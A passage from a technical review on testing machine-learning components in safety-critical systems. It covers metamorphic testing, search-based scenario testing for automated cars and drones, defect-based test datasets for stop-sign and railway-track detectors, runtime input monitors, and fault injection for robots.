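| No entry | No entry | Pass | Neither |

If the relation is valid, a failed test shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. A pass shows only that the answers are consistent. A model that calls every sign "no entry" would pass all of these tests. In the sine example, which Speth and Pretschner run on the whole numbers from 0 to 99, a program that calculated cosines by mistake would pass all 100 tests, because cosines also repeat after 2π. They therefore call a metamorphic relation a *pseudo-oracle*, which indicates only whether outputs are potentially correct.

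A second relation can catch some of these errors. For example, changing the sign of the input should change the sign of a sine but not of a cosine. Labels also help. If the original photograph is labelled and the model classifies it correctly, the cases in the last two rows of the table cannot occur, and the test checks the copy as strictly as a new label would. Applying ten suitable changes to each of 1,000 labelled photographs gives 10,000 more tests without further labelling.

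Speth and Pretschner tried out GeMTest by writing 218 relations for 16 kinds of program, from trigonometric functions to neural networks that classify images or detect objects in laser scans. This shows that the tool can handle many different relations, but they do not report how many defects the relations revealed. They name the added computing time as a drawback, particularly for neural networks, but had not yet measured it. They also ran 489 tests on GeMTest itself, which detected 91% of the faults planted in its code. This is evidence that the tool is reliable, but not that it finds defects in other software.

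GeMTest also leaves the choice of relations to the tester. By Pretschner's definition of a good test, a relation is worth checking if the model might plausibly violate it, and the tester can use flaws in the training data to look for such relations. If almost all the training pictures show fine weather, the tester could add artificial rain to a picture and require the model to find the same pedestrians. The rain has to look realistic, because a model might cope with drawn raindrops and still miss a pedestrian on a wet road at dusk.

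## Finding defects in learned components

An automated car that fails to recognise a cyclist may brake too late. Testers can look for this defect in how the whole car moves, as Pretschner did with his doctoral students Florian Hauer and Tabea Schmidt. They can also look for it in the output of the component that recognises cyclists, as Sahu and Cârlan did with stop signs and railway tracks.

### Searching for dangerous traffic situations

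*Scenario-based testing* starts from a typical traffic situation, such as a lane change. Engineers describe it with parameters, such as the vehicles' speeds and starting positions, and give each parameter a range. Choosing one value for each parameter gives a single test, which runs in a simulator. A motorway scenario with three other cars already has ten parameters in *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2019). Most of the possible tests are useless, for instance because the automated car never changes lanes.

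Because nobody can specify exactly how the car should move in each test, Hauer and colleagues define a *safe operating envelope*, bounded by the lane markings and the safety distances to other vehicles, within which any movement is allowed. Adapting Pretschner's definition, they call a test good if a correct system comes close to the edge of the envelope and a faulty one crosses it. This applies limit testing to the car's behaviour instead of its inputs.

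Suppose an automated car is driving at 110 km/h and another car cuts in, one of the scenario types that Technical University of Munich's *Testing CPS* lists. The parameters are the other car's starting position, its speed and the moment when it changes lanes. Following the templates in *Fitness Functions*, a tester could score each simulation like this, with lower scores marking better tests:

$$f = \begin{cases} 1000 + (s_e - s_c) & \text{if the other car is behind} \\ \min_t \,(d(t) - d_{safe}(t)) & \text{if the other car is ahead} \end{cases}$$

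Here *sₑ* and *s_c* are the positions of the automated car and the other car when the lane change begins, *d*(*t*) is the distance between them at time *t*, and *d_safe*(*t*) is the safety distance at that moment, which depends on their speeds. The first line deals with simulations in which nobody cuts in, because the other car is still behind. Adding 1,000 makes these score worse than any real cut-in, and the rest of the line steers the search towards getting the other car in front. Four simulations might go as follows (the numbers are invented):

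| Other car when it starts to change lanes | Smallest margin to the safety distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m behind | Not relevant | 1,020 |
| 80 m ahead, 110 km/h | 45 m | 45 |
| 60 m ahead, 95 km/h | 12 m | 12 |
| 45 m ahead, 85 km/h | −3 m | −3 |

The search algorithm keeps the simulations with the lowest scores, varies their parameters and runs the new versions. The score also serves as the test oracle, because a negative value means the car came too close. The tester has to choose the parameter ranges carefully, because no driver could keep a safe distance from a car that cuts in 5 metres ahead, so a violation in that case would not reveal a fault.

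### Testing without looking inside

Hauer and Holzmüller recommend this kind of search in *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen* (2019), partly because highly automated cars contain learned functions, which are difficult to verify by examining their internals. The search needs only the vehicles' positions and speeds, which the simulator provides, so nobody has to define what a cyclist looks like. A car that brakes too late fails the test whether the cause is a neural network or a handwritten rule.

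Somebody still has to define the envelope. Traffic rules help with cars, but Pretschner noted in his slides *Testing UAVS* (2021) that drones had few rules and no definition of "safe" behaviour. The envelope also favours overly cautious systems, since a car that never changes lanes cannot make a dangerous lane change. Hauer and Holzmüller therefore suggest also searching for the largest gap that the car does not use.

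Watching only the whole vehicle makes it harder to find defects in learned components. A failed test does not show which component caused the failure, and if the car overlooks a cyclist at a safe distance, the test does not reveal the error. The search also varies only what the parameters describe. If no parameter represents rain, or if the simulated rain looks nothing like real rain, the search will not find a camera's weakness in the rain.

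### Why old tests can stop working

Some companies record real drives and replay them as tests for every new system. In *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme*, Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt (2021) argue that this is essentially random testing, because a situation that challenged one car may be easy for another. They compare it to using the same test for a VW Beetle and a Ferrari.

An experiment by Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2020), in *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea*, supports the argument. They simulated a car changing lanes behind another one. System A planned its lane changes with a gap of half a second. For system B, the researchers raised this to 1.2 seconds, and for system C they also made the car adjust its speed more gently, as a manufacturer might do for comfort. A search with 400 simulations per system looked for each one's worst case,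 and the researchers then ran all three of the resulting tests on all three systems. The table gives the smallest margin to the safety distance in metres:

| Test | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case found for A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| Worst case found for B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Worst case found for C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

System A came 14 metres too close in its own worst case, but it passes both of the tests that the search found for the other systems. Anyone who reused only those two tests would have missed a serious fault, but all three tests expose the fault in system C. The experiment proves that reusing tests can miss a fault, though it does not measure how often this happens. Hauer and colleagues recommend keeping the parameterised scenarios and searching them again for each new version, unless an engineer can justify reusing the old tests.

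The same advice probably applies when developers retrain a neural network, since retraining can change a car's behaviour more than a new controller setting does. However, none of the three systems contained a learned component. The researchers had left out the sensors, and conventional control software drove the car. The experiment shows that the search can find bad driving, but it doesn't show whether the search can find driving errors caused by a learned component.

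### Drones and the limits of the search

In *StellaUAV*, Schmidt and Pretschner (2022) applied the method to PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones. They defined 32 scenarios with different landscapes, winds, fog and obstacles, and limited the obstacles' speed so that a correct drone could avoid them. They ran a search of 500 simulations for each scenario and repeated it three times. The search found violations of the drone's one-metre safety distance in 27 scenarios, all of which included moving obstacles, and none in the five scenarios with only fixed obstacles.

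In one scenario with two moving obstacles, nearly half of the simulations ended in a violation. The search deliberately concentrates on situations where the drone does badly, so this share is not an estimate of how often it would fail on such flights.

Hauer and Holzmüller argue that if a system stays within the envelope in a scenario's worst case, testers can assume it is safe in the whole scenario. This depends on the search algorithm finding the worst case, which no such algorithm can guarantee. When Schmidt and Pretschner combined several search algorithms, they found violations in a scenario that their usual algorithm had rated safe.

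Testers also need to know which scenarios and parameters to include. Schmidt and Pretschner assumed that combining conditions in pairs would provoke every relevant failure, but they concede that some faults may need three conditions at once. They call defining a proper defect hypothesis an open research challenge. Their scenarios are thus a weak kind of failure model, much like those in Holling's Controller Tester, and testers can learn little from them about where to expect bad behaviour.

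### Sahu and Cârlan's process

Sahu and Cârlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, start from the data that developers use to test a learned component. Pretschner is not an author, although Cârlan had written two papers on safety architectures with him, according to the publication list dblp's *Alexander Pretschner*. They define a good test dataset as one that confronts the component with problematic inputs, and an adequate one as a dataset that uncovers defects from every safety-critical class that engineers have identified. Their process has four steps:

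1. Choose a way of measuring or challenging the data, and identify the class of defects that it addresses.
2. Apply it. If the data miss the target value, which engineers derive from the safety requirements, add new data.
3. Measure how well the component performs on the new data. A fall in performance indicates that the data are effective, and engineers can use a threshold to filter out the rest.
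4. If necessary, choose another measure and repeat the process.

The defect classes concern either the component's answers or the data:

| Defect class | How Sahu and Cârlan look for it |
|---|---|
| Missed objects | The *false negative rate*, here the share of stop signs that the component misses |
| False detections | The *false positive rate*, here the share of other signs that it takes for stop signs |
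| Gaps in the conditions covered | *k-projection coverage*, the share of all combinations of *k* conditions that occur in the data |
| Gaps in the neuron patterns covered | The same kind of coverage for combinations of active neurons in the network |
| Sensitivity to disturbances | *Perturbation loss*, the fall in performance after someone adds snow or noise to the images |

Suppose the conditions are weather (sun, rain or fog), light (day or night) and sign size (small or large). There are 12 complete combinations and 16 pairs, such as "fog and night". With *k* = 2, six well-chosen pictures cover all the pairs, because each picture covers three. This keeps the dataset manageable, but a pair counts as covered even if it appears in only one picture. Sahu and Cârlan acknowledge that the measure therefore does not ensure a balanced dataset.

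### Stop signs and railway tracks

Sahu and Cârlan used nn-dependability-kit, an open-source toolbox for neural networks, to try the process on two components. The stop-sign component used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains photos of 43 kinds of sign. The other component marks the railway track in pictures taken from trains and trams. Sahu and Cârlan trained it on 4,200 images from the RailSem19 dataset and tested it on 1,000.

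For the railway images, they measured the *mean intersection over union*. For each class of object, this metric divides the number of pixels that the component correctly assigns to the class by the number that either the component or the correct labelling assigns to it. The metric averages these ratios over all classes, and a perfect result is 100%.

| Component | Change to the test images | Measure | Before | After |
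|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Artificial snow | Signs missed | 3.33% | 32.6% |
| Stop signs | Images that fill gaps in neuron patterns | Signs missed | 3.33% | 98.33% |
| Stop signs | Noise designed to make other signs pass for stop signs | False detections | Not given | 25.82% |
| Railway tracks | Artificial fog | Mean intersection over union | 57.68% | 43.87% |
| Railway tracks | Random noise | Mean intersection over union | 57.89% | 4.83% |

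The snow result is a good example of defect-based testing. The component missed almost ten times as many signs in snow. If real snow has a similar effect, testing for a suspected lack of snowy pictures was much better than testing on ordinary pictures chosen at random.

The fog result is weaker support for the coverage measure. The railway images covered 712 of 714 pairs of conditions, although they included no fog. Fog was not on the list of conditions, so its absence did not count as a gap, and somebody had to notice that it was missing.

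The two most dramatic results are the hardest to interpret. When a component misses 98% of the stop signs in artificial images, the signs may no longer look much like stop signs, and Sahu and Cârlan do not report whether people could still recognise them. They warn that engineers should check whether artificial disturbances can occur in the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the vehicle is meant to work.

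They had planned for engineers to collect new data on test tracks or roads, but used altered images because they lacked the resources. They describe both case studies as small and say the process is only as good as the measures engineers choose. They leave that choice to future work.

### A different meaning of "defect model"

Sahu and Cârlan call defect models "single instances of defect classes" and write that a fall in performance means that testing has detected some. They use the term for the problem that a test finds, rather than for the description that produces the test, as Pretschner does. In Holling's terms, "pictures with snow" would be a failure model.

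Sahu and Cârlan also use the fitness function differently from Hauer, to evaluate data that engineers have already added rather than to guide the search to the next test.

If new data count as effective only when performance falls, snowy pictures seem worthless whenever the component handles snow perfectly. This criterion is close to the textbook definition of a good test, which Pretschner rejected. By his definition, the snowy pictures are good tests even if the component passes, so engineers who follow the process would do better to keep them.

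### Finding failures is not measuring risk

A fall in performance shows that the new data are harder than the old, but not that the difference matters on the road. Almost any component does worse with enough added noise. Sahu and Cârlan do not compare their choice of data with randomly chosen disturbances, so their results cannot show how much the process contributed.

An enriched dataset also gives a misleading picture of how often the component fails in operation. Suppose it misses 2% of stop signs in clear weather and 20% in snow, and it snows 5% of the time. Let *wᵢ* be the share of signs that the car meets in condition *i*, and *pᵢ* the share of those that it misses. The overall miss rate is

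$$p = \sum_i w_i \, p_i = 0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$$

If half of the test pictures show snow, the component misses 11% of the signs in the test. Both figures are correct, but only 2.9% describes the car's normal use. The enriched dataset is still valuable because it lets developers study misses in snow with far fewer pictures. In normal use, snow is present only 5% of the time but accounts for about a third of all misses.

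Testers can convert one figure into the other if they know how often it snows and if their snowy pictures are typical. The filter in the third step can make those pictures atypical. If engineers keep only the snowy pictures that the component got wrong, its miss rate in snow appears to be 100%, and the same formula gives 6.9%. A company therefore needs a separate, representative dataset for estimating risk. For rare and serious failures, that dataset may have to be enormous, which is why Sahu and Cârlan looked for a smaller and harder one.

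### Monitoring inputs that nobody tested

A vehicle will meet conditions that even good test data do not cover. Sahu and Cârlan propose a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks each input while the system is running and blocks the component's output if the input is too unfamiliar. Their monitor compares the pattern of active neurons with patterns that the network produced on known data.

The component missed 32.6% of snowy signs without the monitor, but only 7.9% of those the monitor let through. The monitor helped little against the deliberately misleading noise, reducing false detections only from 25.82% to 22.5%.

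Sahu and Cârlan do not report how many pictures the monitor blocked. To reduce the miss rate in snow this far, it must have blocked at least 27% of the snowy signs, even if it blocked only those that the component would have missed. It probably blocked more, including some that the component would have recognised. When the monitor blocks a picture, the car needs another safe way to react, such as slowing down. A monitor that blocks too many pictures in good weather would make the car impractical.

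Sahu and Cârlan suggest using the failures that the monitor misses to estimate the remaining risk, and adding them to the next version of the test data. The estimate is valid only if engineers count those failures under normal driving conditions.

### Newer fault models

Recent work on robots comes closer to Pretschner's original idea of a fault model. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the safety literature to define eight kinds of fault that a tester can inject into a simulation of a robot with learned behaviour. The faults affect what the robot perceives, the instruction it receives, its surroundings, its actions or their timing. One fault swaps the roles of two objects in the instruction, and another makes the robot let go of an object before the receiver is ready.

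Tian and colleagues tested two kinds of learned control on six tasks. They planned tests for all 74 suitable combinations of task, control and fault, and obtained valid results for 63. In 82 runs, the robot completed its task but violated a safety rule. Testing only for task success would have missed these violations.

Choosing faults systematically covered more kinds of danger than choosing valid faults at random, but it exposed the robot to a safety challenge about as often. Both methods drew on the same eight kinds of fault, so this result does not count against the fault model itself. It suggests that the model is useful mainly as a list of faults to try, and that the order matters less.

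Pretschner's group has also turned to neural networks. For 2025, dblp lists one paper he co-wrote on generating test cases for them and another on assessing the quality of their test data. fortiss' *Automated Software Testing* now also includes evaluating applications built on language models. The swapped instruction in *EAST* hints at what a fault model for language models could contain, although Tian and colleagues judge the robot's movements, not its understanding of language.

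All of these methods depend on artificial faults resembling real ones. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022), in *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems*, warn that testing tools may look better than they are if researchers evaluate them only on artificial bugs. So they collected 100 real, reproducible bugs from machine learning programs. This was laborious because they could reproduce only about 5% of the bugs they reviewed on GitHub. Their collection covers mistakes in code but not flaws in data, so it cannot show whether a network that fails in artificial snow would also fail in a real snowstorm. Sahu and Cârlan also leave open whether artificial test data can replace real data.
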